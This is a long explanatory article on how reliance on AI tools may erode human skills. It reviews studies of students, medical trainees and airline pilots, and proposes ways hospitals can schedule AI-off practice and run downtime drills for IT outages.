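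In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues report three online experiments with 1,222 US adults. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, some as simple as 5/6 − 1/3 and some with three steps. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

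The second experiment repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading-comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the final three questions, when nobody had AI. The last column gives the difference in questions solved, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group | Effect size |
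|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the repeat experiment, everyone first took a short test without help, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

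In all three experiments, about half of the AI group's extra failures were skipped questions, and the rest were wrong answers. People seem to have become both less willing to try and less accurate, although the difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance.

How people used the AI may matter too. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The hints may not be why they did better than those who asked for answers, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the control group, which hadn't used it either. They were presumably better at fractions or more motivated, and the same may be true of the people who asked for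 hints.

### From fractions to medicine

These experiments are a reason to worry about trainees, but they are weak evidence of how large the problem would be in a hospital or an army. The participants used AI for about 15 minutes, took the test immediately afterwards and faced no penalty for skipping questions. Doctors can't skip patients, although they can examine them less thoroughly. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

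The participants could also already do simple fractions, so the experiments show what happens when people miss some practice in a skill they have. This is closer to deskilling than to never-skilling. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hamsa Bastani and others that is closer to never-skilling. High-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, and a version designed to tutor them partly reduced the harm.

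Studies of medical trainees have been more encouraging, but most are small. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (2026), Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues randomly assigned Saudi students to one of two one-hour classes on judging the depth of tooth decay from X-rays. Both classes used the same 20 images, but one also showed a copy of each image with an AI's coloured markings. The next day, 79 students took a test without AI. Those who had seen the markings averaged 27.7 out of 60, and the others 27.4.

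The AI did no obvious harm, but neither class seems to have taught the students much. Both groups had scored slightly higher on a similar test four weeks before the class, at 30.0 and 28.8. If nobody learns, a trial can't show whether AI helps or hinders learning. The AI group's answers were only slightly closer to the correct depth on average, with an error of 0.90 against 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, and both groups had made smaller errors before the class. Alkattan and colleagues nevertheless cite this difference as evidence that the AI made students more efficient. The AI group finished the final test three minutes sooner, but it had been almost three minutes faster before the class too, and both groups sped up by about four minutes.

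AI seems to have helped people learn to stitch a kidney wound with a surgical robot. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, software showed learners the path an expert's instrument would take. They did better than a control group in three assessments taken without the guidance, and by the last one they were ahead on six measures. The learners still had to make every stitch themselves, whereas Liu's participants could leave the whole problem to GPT-5.

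AI has also done well as a substitute for a teacher. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to interpret breast ultrasound. The average score was 52 for those who learned with diagnostic software, 54 for those taught in person by an expert, and 38 for those who studied alone. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined three studies of simulated surgery, with 159 participants, and found slightly better technical skill after AI tutoring. But one study with a high risk of bias accounted for 80% of the weight, and the advantage could be due to chance if any one of the three studies is left out.

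The best result for unaided work on real patients comes from Orzeszko and colleagues, who compared six new endoscopists in Kraków. Three had trained with computer-aided detection (CADe) and three without it, and each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 unaided procedures each, the CADe-trained endoscopists had an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although inspection time was missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that they learned to look more carefully from the frequent alerts during training. That is plausible, but the study was very small and retrospective.

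Many other studies tested trainees only with the AI switched on. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a trial in which CADe raised trainees' ADR by 13 percentage points. The relative increase was 58% among beginners and 36% among intermediate trainees. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues had eight radiology residents score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays with and without AI. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (2026), Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues cite the residents' fewer errors with AI as evidence that it can "upskill" trainees. But a trainee may do better with AI without having learned anything. The endoscopy result suggests that beginners would lose the most when CADe stops working.

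The Norwegian trial tested less experienced doctors after CADe was removed and found no clear lasting gain or loss. However, three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that final period, far too few to judge each of them individually. Pedersen and colleagues had aimed for at least 100 per doctor.

Nobody has yet shown never-skilling directly in medical trainees. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* describes a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper on the subject as "a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon". Monnerat also suggests that AI that supplies a diagnosis may carry different risks from AI that asks questions and gives feedback. The studies above fit that idea, but they differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

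There appears to be no comparable trial with intelligence analysts or military planners. Their work may be more like the fraction problems in Liu's study than the robot stitching, because an analyst who asks a chatbot for a summary gets a finished product. I expect a trainee who always relies on such summaries to learn less about the underlying documents, but I am guessing from other kinds of work.

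### When to introduce the AI

Medical educators disagree about when trainees should start using AI, and some want them to learn the task unaided first. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that an experienced surgeon can check an AI's recommendation against years of cases, while a trainee may have nothing to check it against. In its example, software immediately classifies a complex fracture and recommends how to fix it, and the resident planning the treatment may become very good at verifying plans without ever learning to make one. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, likewise want students and residents to practise reasoning without support from early in their training.

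The same argument applies to the skills that Reid wants soldiers to keep. A squad leader who has always navigated by screen never learned another way to do it if the screen fails, so soldiers have to learn to read a map before they learn to use the screen.

Teaching without AI can harm patients, though. If CADe would raise a trainee's ADR by 13 percentage points throughout 500 supervised colonoscopies, a trainee working without it would find adenomas in about 65 fewer patients. The supervisor would catch some of the missed adenomas, and could catch more by watching a second screen with CADe on while the trainee searches unaided.

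Other educators would allow AI from the start, as long as trainees give their own answer first. An article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) describes guidance that students should use their brain first and check AI second. Teachers should also show them how to criticise its output and have them reflect on whether it helped. Oettl and colleagues argue that every suggestion a doctor has to confirm or override is a small lesson. These lessons should work best when the doctor later learns whether the suggestion was right.

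Reid believes the Army needs AI in order to act faster than its enemies. Soldiers who will fight with this software should therefore start using it early in their training, so that they have time to learn where it goes wrong.

The aircraft experiments showed that answering first does not reliably protect people from bad advice. In teaching, its main purpose is to make trainees practise. A trainee can satisfy the rule with a five-second guess, so the supervisor has to ask how the trainee reached the answer. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a framework for such conversations, DEFT-AI, which covers the trainee's diagnosis and evidence, the supervisor's feedback and teaching, and a recommendation on using AI. Oettl and colleagues acknowledge the practical difficulty that trainees may know the tools better than their supervisors.

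A third approach is to let trainees use AI but regularly give them cases without it. El Tarhouny and Farghaly want hospitals to schedule practice sessions without digital aids and to accept some inefficiency and risk in them. With real patients, the supervisor would have to keep that risk very small. The military has another reason for such practice. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real.

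Occasional unaided cases can maintain a skill, but they are probably a poor way to build one. Someone who has read every scan with AI for a year will not learn to read alone from one afternoon a month, though the session would at least reveal the problem. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) reports concern that students may never develop critical thinking, and describes students who don't know when to trust an AI's output. Only cases with AI, including some in which it is wrong, can test whether students know when to trust it.

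The calculator is a better argument for teaching the basics first than for leaving them out, though people who think these worries are excessive often cite it. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that schools adapted to calculators by preserving pupils' core skills. It also replies to Oettl and colleagues, who argue that calculators freed mathematicians for harder problems and that AI will do the same for doctors. Its objection is that AI is moving into judgement and interpretation, the work that doctors are supposed to be free to do.

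No trial appears to have compared these approaches, but they can be used in sequence. For a task that needs a human fallback, trainees could work without AI until they meet the department's standard. They could then start using AI, giving their own answer first each time, and still do regular cases without it. A standard is better than a fixed number of months because some trainees learn much faster than others. For a task that doesn't need a human fallback, the stage without AI may not be worth the time.

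### Why trained people forget

The most obvious influence on skill fade is how long someone goes without practice. In a 1998 meta-analysis, the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles. They found almost no loss within a day of training, but after more than a year without practice the loss was about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put the average person below roughly 92% of people who had just finished training. Physical skills lasted better than cognitive ones.

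An older flying experiment found the same difference within a single job. In 1971, Robert Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months, then retested them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that pilots who had learned well could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but were much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising problems. Casner and colleagues conclude that hand skills need thorough initial training and occasional practice, while cognitive skills need frequent practice however well people first learned them.

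AI mostly takes over cognitive work, so an analyst who uses Claude may stop practicing the skills that fade fastest.

People who use AI keep handling the same material while software does part of the thinking, so a study of people who stopped work completely for four months may exaggerate how much skill AI users lose. Airline pilots are a closer comparison, since they fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation.

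### What airline pilots lose

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. All had trained thoroughly in flying without an autopilot or a flight director, the display that shows a pilot which way to steer. Only two said they still practised this even sometimes.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. On the arrival, with both systems off, they strayed off course in 1 of 48 assignments, missed the assigned speed in 7 and missed the altitude in 5. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0, 4 and 1. The differences could be due to chance.

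Navigation was much worse. When the pilots had to find their way without the flight computer, which none of them ever practised, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error. Most could still tune the old radio equipment and fly to the first beacon, but they had trouble later, when they had to work out where they were and what to do next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

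The pilots also had difficulty with faulty instruments. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warnings and gave each pilot a bad altimeter, a bad compass reading and, finally, false airspeeds throughout the cockpit. Almost every pilot said aloud that something was wrong. But five of the 16 did not check the faulty altimeter against the others, and all five left their assigned altitude. With the false airspeeds, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

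The results fit Mengelkoch's, but they don't prove that automation caused the errors. The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and navigating may be harder than holding a course. The copilot was also told not to point out mistakes, which a real copilot would do. The experiment does show that a pilot can seem competent at the controls and still be unable to manage the flight. A hospital that checks only whether its endoscopists can handle the camera could likewise miss weaknesses in their other skills.

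Two German studies found more damage to hand-flying skills. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had over four times as many flying hours but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. The airline chose nearly all the pilots at random and put the test on their work schedule, which avoided relying on volunteers, who may be unusually confident.

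In the simulator, the autopilot failed before landing, and the pilots had to follow the radio beams to the runway by hand. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed outside the limits for a pilot's licence. These numbers are so small that chance could just about explain the difference. But the captains' typical deviation from the correct path was also more than twice the first officers', both vertically and sideways, and chance is very unlikely to explain that.

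The captains were also 20 years older on average, had left flight school much longer ago and flew a far heavier aircraft. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) addressed part of this problem by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups: captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Whether pilots flew long-haul or short-haul predicted their performance better than anything else. Recent practice mattered significantly more than total experience or time since flight school.

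The American and German findings conflict less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as missing an altitude by more than 300 feet, while the German researchers measured small deviations on a precise approach, so a pilot could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Hand-flying skill seems to decline without disappearing, and years of experience do not make up for a lack of recent practice. The same may be true of a senior radiologist who has used AI for years, so seniority is a poor reason to excuse anyone from practising.

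Practice also has to resemble the failures people will face. In Casner's experiment, pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings did no better than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Similarly, if a radiology department used the same 30 scans every year, its staff would probably get better at reading only those scans.

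Skill may also depend on what people do while the automation is running. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more often tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps they had stopped following the route while the computer flew it, although weaker pilots may also daydream more. If attention does preserve skill, a radiologist who forms her own opinion before opening the AI's result gets some practice with every patient.

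### Working out a refresher interval

The US Army has published a way to estimate how often people need a refresher on tasks with clear steps. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) gives trainers up to ten questions to answer about a task. Each answer earns points, and a lower total means soldiers will forget the task sooner. A table converts the total into the share of a unit that could still do the task after a given time without practice, up to a year. The researchers used field tests of Army troops to develop and check the method.

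Take a soldier who has to find his position without satellite navigation. He takes compass bearings to two landmarks, adjusts them for the difference between magnetic and map north, draws the lines on a paper map and reads the coordinates where they cross. A trainer might score the task like this:

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Does the soldier have a job or memory aid? | No | 0 |
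| How good is the aid? | Not applicable | – |
| How many steps are there? | Six to ten | 12 |
| Do the steps have a fixed order? | Yes, all of them | 5 |
| Do the steps themselves show whether he is doing it right? | Only a few | 11 |
| Is there a time limit? | Yes, but it is fairly easy to meet | 35 |
| How much thinking does it take? | Simple comparisons and sums | 28 |
| How many facts must he remember? | One to three | 18 |
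| How hard are they to remember? | Not hard | 31 |
| How much hand skill does it take? | A little | 0 |
| Total | | 140 |

According to the manual, a total of 140 means that 36% of soldiers could still do the task 16 weeks after they last practised it.

The commander then has to decide how many soldiers must be able to do it at any time. A trainer would look up the matching interval in the manual's weekly table, but a simple formula gives a rough answer. Suppose that everyone can do the task just after practice, and that the same proportion of those who still can forget it each week. The share remaining after t weeks is then

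R = 0.36^(t/16)

which means that about 6% of the remaining soldiers lose the skill each week.

| Share who must still be able to do it | Longest gap between refreshers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.5 weeks |
| 70% | 5.6 weeks |
| 50% | 10.9 weeks |

A commander who wants at least 70% would schedule a refresher every five weeks, or about ten a year. A commander with 20 such tasks would not have time for that many refreshers. Soldiers may forget more slowly after several refreshers, so it would make sense to test them and lengthen the interval if they do well.

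A good instruction card could save much of that time. If the Army gave each soldier a card so clear that he needed no other help, the trainer would skip the questions about steps and the total would rise to 174. Soldiers would have to carry the card on paper. Hospitals could also use well-designed forms to remind people of each step in downtime procedures, such as ordering blood or prescribing drugs on paper.

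### Why diagnosis is harder to schedule

The Army's method gives strange answers for diagnostic tasks such as reading a mammogram without AI. The manual counts identifying a tank as one step because nobody can observe the decisions involved, so reading a mammogram would presumably also count as one step, which scores 25 points. Having no time limit adds 40 points, complex thinking adds 3, and needing no hand skill adds 2. The radiologist also has to remember many difficult facts, which adds no points.

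The total is 70, half the map task's score, so the method would predict that well under 36% of radiologists could still read a mammogram after 16 weeks away. Few hospitals would expect most radiologists to lose this skill during four months of parental leave.

The likely reason is that none of the ten questions covers how well the person first learned the task. A soldier may have learned to plot a position in a short course, while a radiologist may have read mammograms for 20 years. The manual also predicts only whether people will pass or fail a test of the whole task. Radiologists rarely lose the whole skill at once. They are more likely to miss a few extra cancers, perhaps only the faint or unusual ones, and could still pass such a test.

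The method also assumes no practice between refreshers. A radiologist who uses AI still looks at scans every day, but nobody knows how much of that counts as practice. It may depend on whether she searches the image herself or goes straight to the AI's marks. Even for soldiers, Rose and colleagues warn that the method cannot predict how any individual will perform or show which tasks are most important.

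A hospital would do better to find the interval by experiment. It could randomly assign radiologists to practise without AI every one, three or six months, and test them all on new cases after a year, just before their next practice was due. The hospital could then choose the longest interval at which radiologists still met its standard. A single department would have too few radiologists to detect small differences, so several hospitals would need to pool their results. Until someone does this, any fixed interval for diagnostic practice is mostly a guess, and a hospital that chooses one should keep testing its radiologists without AI to see whether the interval is short enough.

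## Running a hospital drill without the AI or the computers

A failure that disables the AI may also disable the network, records and image archive, so a radiologist who can read a scan without AI may still be unable to open it. Little information is available about failures that affect only the AI tools. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, expanded its reporting network in August 2026 to cover AI errors and malfunctions because of a gap in the data, according to *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026). For now, hospitals have to learn mostly from outages that took down many systems at once.

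### What happens in a real outage

On 13 October 2021, ransomware locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed hospital in Israel. Ransomware is malicious software that blocks access to a system until the owner pays. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff did not know which patients were on their wards or who had appointments. The hospital stopped all procedures that were not life-saving and asked ambulances to take milder cases elsewhere.

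Staff improvised much of what followed. They labelled blood tubes by hand, phoned results to the wards and photographed scans with smartphones for radiologists to assess. Within two or three days, they had Word templates for admissions, procedures and discharges. They used laptops with mobile connections to look up patients' histories in a national system. Hospitals elsewhere may not have such a system.

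Full recovery took eight weeks. The laboratory system came back in the first week after the attack, the image archive in the second, the electronic records in the fourth and email in the eighth. Abbou and colleagues compared activity in this period with the same weeks of 2019:

| Weekly average | 2019 | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 243 | 143 |
| Emergency department visits | 2,480 | 2,084 |
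| Outpatient imaging | 2,526 | 2,014 |
| Births | 86 | 79 |
| Heart catheterisations | 27 | 28 |

The hospital kept doing urgent work and cut what it could postpone or send elsewhere. But these figures don't include errors, so they don't show whether the 28 catheterisations were as safe as usual.

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was shorter but affected far more hospitals. A faulty update to the company's security software disabled computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions detected at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. The study examined nearly 1,100 internet-based services, 239 of which directly supported patient care. It did not count injured patients. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled all non-emergency surgery, according to Healthcare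 Brew's *hospital services shut down following crowdstrike outage* (2024).

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best estimate of harm. It links US ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The attacked hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). If 3 in 100 such patients would normally have died, there would be about one extra death per 100.

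This is fairly strong evidence that outages kill people. Although ambulance diversions change which patients arrive after an attack, they don't affect which patients were already admitted. Neprash and colleagues also compared attacked hospitals with others that were attacked later, which makes it less likely that the results reflect worse hospitals being attacked. However, an average across many attacks doesn't show what the patients died of, and some attacks barely disrupt care.

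*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 132 kinds of harm from 59 published studies and another 184 from posts on the discussion website Reddit. Two groups of patients stood out. Some, such as those with strokes or major injuries, could be harmed by a delay of even minutes. Others, such as people with cancer or diabetes, depended on digital systems and could deteriorate quickly without them. The list can't show how common each harm is, and Reddit posts are hard to verify, but it is a good source of scenarios for a drill.

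### Two exercises that test different things

Hospitals can rehearse in two ways. In an AI-off session, staff work without the AI but still have the records, phones and image archive, so they practise using their own judgement. In a downtime drill, they also lose the records and the network, and mainly practise the downtime procedure, which is the hospital's written method for continuing care without its computers.

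Downtime drills and AI-off sessions can't replace each other. A radiologist who misses a fracture in a downtime drill may have been looking at a phone photograph with no earlier scan for comparison, so the hospital learns little about whether AI has weakened her skill. Conversely, a department could do well in AI-off sessions for years without anyone knowing where to find the paper request forms.

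### Designing an AI-off session

Some specialist societies have begun to address the loss of skills, but with little practical detail. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve independent reasoning, along with training that maintains hands-on judgement. It gives no guidance on how often to practise, on which cases or to what standard. Its advice is based on expert discussion, and few AI tools are yet in routine use in transplantation.

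The British Society of Echocardiography, whose members examine hearts with ultrasound, also lists deskilling as a concern. Its main remedy is education in data, AI interpretation and quality assurance (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*). That may help staff question an AI's measurement of a heart, but it gives them no practice in making the measurement themselves. Patients the society consulted wanted staff to stay competent for when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

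A hospital that wants to hold AI-off sessions therefore has to settle the details itself. In breast screening, for example, each radiologist might read 60 archived mammograms, 20 of which show a cancer. The organisers should include many cancers that the AI finds easily and people find hard, because those are the ones the hospital would miss in an outage. They should also use a new set of scans for each session, taken on the hospital's current machines.

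Staff can also practise on the day's real, non-urgent scans by reading them before they open the AI's result. If their reading differs from the AI's, a colleague looks at the scan too. Every patient still gets the benefit of the AI, and the conditions are more realistic than in a test. But the hospital may not learn the correct answer for months or years, so it needs the archived cases for scoring.

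A practice session every three months is a reasonable starting guess, with fewer for people who do well and an extra one for anyone returning from long leave. A colleague who did not take part should mark the answers, and each radiologist should review her missed cancers the same day. The hospital's patient-safety committee should see the department's overall trend, since the head of a busy department has some incentive to overlook a decline that would take staff time to fix.

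It is harder to decide what score should trigger retraining. Suppose that the standard is to find 80% of the cancers, and that one radiologist still meets it while a colleague has slipped to 60%. With only 20 cancers in the set, luck will sometimes make the first look bad and the second look good. The table shows how often each would be sent for retraining under three rules, treating each cancer as equally hard to find:

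| Rule for retraining | Radiologist who finds 80% | Radiologist who finds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more misses in one set | 20% | 87% |
| Eight or more misses in one set | 3% | 58% |
| Six or more misses in one set, then again in a second set | 4% | 76% |

The third rule is the best compromise. It rarely penalises a competent radiologist, catches most of those whose skills have declined, and requires a second set of scans only from people who did badly on the first. The hospital also needs to limit false alarms among the 40 healthy scans, or a radiologist could pass by marking every scan as abnormal.

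Retraining should focus on what the person missed. Someone who overlooks faint calcium deposits needs to read many examples with the answers provided, then pass a new test. Until then she can keep working with the AI, but the hospital shouldn't count her among the staff who can take over if it fails. If a third of the department fails the test, the organisers should check whether the cases were unusually hard before retraining anyone.

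### What hospitals have learned from downtime drills

Published results are easier to find for downtime drills. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes a drill at the university hospital in Ulm, Germany, on 17 May 2022, in which staff rehearsed the first 72 hours of a ransomware attack in three hours. Radiology, the pharmacy, the chemistry laboratory and the data centre took part. Normal care continued while a second shift worked in parallel on paper, with equipment that stood in for disconnected machines. Only one or two people in each department knew the plan in advance.

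Before preparations for the drill began, only one of 60 units in the hospital had a written plan for an IT outage. Eight months later, nearly nine in ten had one, and Pfenninger and colleagues considered this preparation more valuable than the drill itself. They expected departments to manage only a quarter to a third of their normal workload in a real outage. Participants rated the exercise's usefulness at 85% but their own and the hospital's readiness at only 34%.

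A South Korean drill in July 2024 had better results but was less demanding. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how 60 staff guided seven simulated outpatients through a virtual copy of Yongin Severance Hospital. All seven got from registration to payment, in 25 to 47 minutes each. But everyone sat in one computer room, the network still worked, and staff had an emergency prescribing program. The drill exposed faults in that program, such as problems with user permissions, but did not show whether staff could have coped on paper.

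### The stages of a downtime drill

**Declaring the outage.** Staff can lose a lot of time before anyone realises how serious the problem is. During an eight-hour outage in intensive care at King's College Hospital in London, patchy network loss delayed diagnosis of the fault by making it hard to tell whether the network or the main server had failed (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019, in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*). A drill should therefore start with a few odd faults instead of an announcement. The hospital should also name someone on each shift who can declare an outage without waiting for a manager.

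False data is even harder to recognise. Bae and colleagues describe a German exercise in which 20 intensive care nurses looked after actors while the organisers manipulated the readings on the monitors. Only about 60% of the nurses recognised that something was wrong with the equipment.

Paper forms for orders and results have to be on the ward before the network goes down, because nobody can print them afterwards. Somebody also has to carry them. Ulm planned a regular round to collect and deliver documents, and recruited nursing students to help with the writing. Phones may fail too. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* reports that an attack on a US hospital network in October 2020 took out the phones and email as well as the records. Ulm had about 170 emergency phones, but during the drill reception was poor in parts of the buildings, and the closing video call failed because too many of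 the phones couldn't connect to the internet.

Younger staff have often never worked without computers. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a survey at a trauma centre after a ransomware attack. Trainee surgeons who were good with digital systems struggled with manual ones, and senior surgeons had to teach them during the crisis. This was a case of never-skilling, although no AI was involved. A hospital should therefore run its drill with the staff who would be on duty, including junior night staff, rather than with volunteers who helped write the plan.

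**Medication checks.** Staff using paper charts lose the prescribing software's warnings about allergies, dangerous combinations and excessive doses. *Empowering the nursing workforce for cyber-resilience* links the loss of pharmacy systems to errors in giving drugs. Pfenninger and colleagues mention a report that a child in the United States received five times the correct dose after a 2022 attack, although the link is only alleged. Organisers can test manual checks by planting a tenfold overdose, a drug the patient is allergic to and two patients with the same surname, then counting how many of these the second checker catches. At Hillel Yaffe, two midwives confirmed the identity of every newborn, and doctors kept blood transfusions to a minimum because they couldn't look up earlier blood types.

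**Diverting patients.** Sending patients elsewhere seems to work reasonably well when only one hospital is down. An earlier draft of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, found that neighbouring hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients, with no rise in deaths among those they admitted. Diversion can still strain the neighbours, and *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* reports that one attack did. The neighbours may also be down. Bae and colleagues cite a review of 39 IT outages that disrupted emergency care in Dutch hospitals over 20 years, and 44% of those outages affected several sites at once. A drill should include a real call to the next hospital to ask how many patients it could take that day. Later in the drill, the organisers can announce that the next hospital has lost its computers too.

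Some treatments cannot be given without computers. After an attack on a supplier's cloud storage, Yale New Haven Health could not give radiotherapy to more than 200 cancer patients for over a week and had to transfer them, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper by medical physicists. For such treatments, the hospital needs an agreement with another provider, preferably one that uses a different supplier.

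**Restoring and reconciling records.** When the computers come back, staff have to add every paper order, result and dose to the right patient's record while new patients keep arriving. *Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* warns that errors are more likely when radiotherapy restarts after an attack. This may be because staff have to establish exactly which treatments each patient has already had. A drill that ends when the computers return doesn't test any of this. The hospital also needs a list of the scans that staff read without AI, so it can recheck them later.

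### A four-hour drill for an imaging department

Imaging departments can lose their AI while keeping their scanners. Pfenninger and colleagues expected X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound machines in Ulm to keep working in an IT outage. Staff would view images on the machine itself or copy them to a disc. They would not have the image archive or the software that analyses brain scans for stroke or marks possible growths in the lungs.

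This example drill has not been tested. Real patients stay with the normal staff and systems while a separate team of two radiologists, two radiographers, a clerk and a runner handles 24 simulated requests, using archived scans with the names changed. An emergency doctor sends the requests on behalf of the wards, and a drill leader keeps time. A safety officer makes sure that no simulated order reaches a real patient, and can stop the drill if the department needs its staff back.

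| Time | What happens | Who leads | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00–13:20 | The team's AI stops, then its archive, then its phones | Senior radiographer | Declares an outage within 15 minutes and alerts the emergency department within 5 more |
| 13:20–13:45 | The team sets up paper forms, spare phones and a standalone laptop | Clerk | Finds everything without help and reaches every number on the phone list |
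| 13:45–15:15 | The 24 requests arrive, including 4 urgent ones, 2 with the wrong identity and 2 for patients allergic to the contrast dye | First radiologist | Delivers all 4 urgent reports within 30 minutes and catches all 4 planted errors |
| 15:15–15:45 | The emergency doctor asks whether to divert stroke patients, and the nearest hospital then says it is full | Second radiologist | Decides within 10 minutes and names an alternative |
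| 15:45–16:30 | The systems return, and the team enters its paper reports in a training copy of the records | Clerk | Matches all 24 requests to the right patient and lists every scan for a later AI reading |
| 16:30–17:00 | The team reviews what went wrong | Drill leader | Gives each problem an owner and a deadline |

The 30-minute limit is a guess. For comparison, *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports that staff took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out an order during one planned night-time shutdown. Those staff had advance warning and an emergency ordering program, so a team working on paper would probably be slower. For a suspected stroke, even 30 minutes may be too long, so the hospital should use its normal stroke target if it can.

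The drill has no pass mark for how accurately the radiologists read the scans, because a few misses would mean very little. If eight of the 24 scans showed something abnormal, a radiologist who normally finds 80% of abnormalities would find all eight only about 17% of the time. The AI-off session is a better place to measure accuracy. Meeting the strict marks for identity and allergies also proves less than it seems to, because a team that makes no mistakes on 24 requests could still have a true error rate of almost 12%. The drill is good at finding missing forms, dead phones and confused roles, but the hospital shouldn't treat a pass as proof of safety.

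### Withholding a useful tool from patients

Switching AI off may harm the patients who are there that day. In the Veterans study, CADe raised adenoma detection by about 4.9 percentage points. A hospital that turns CADe off so that its doctors can practise will probably miss more adenomas, and the patients affected gain nothing in return.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the objection is strong. Suppose a hospital performs 5,000 colonoscopies a year and does one in 20 without CADe. Doctors would miss adenomas in about 12 of those 250 patients. Even if this practice completely prevented a six-point drop in detection, like the one in Poland, during outages, the hospital would have to perform about 200 colonoscopies during outages to find adenomas in 12 extra patients. At 20 a day, that is ten working days of outage every year, and few hospitals are likely to lose CADe for that long. Practising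 on real patients might still be worthwhile if it also made doctors better at noticing CADe's errors on ordinary days, but nobody has shown that it does.

For most tasks, the hospital can avoid putting patients at risk by using archived cases or simulators. Doctors can also read live scans without AI, then read them again with it before the report goes out. This takes a little longer but doesn't harm the patient if the scan isn't urgent. As with any test of unaided skill, people may not behave quite as they would in a real outage.

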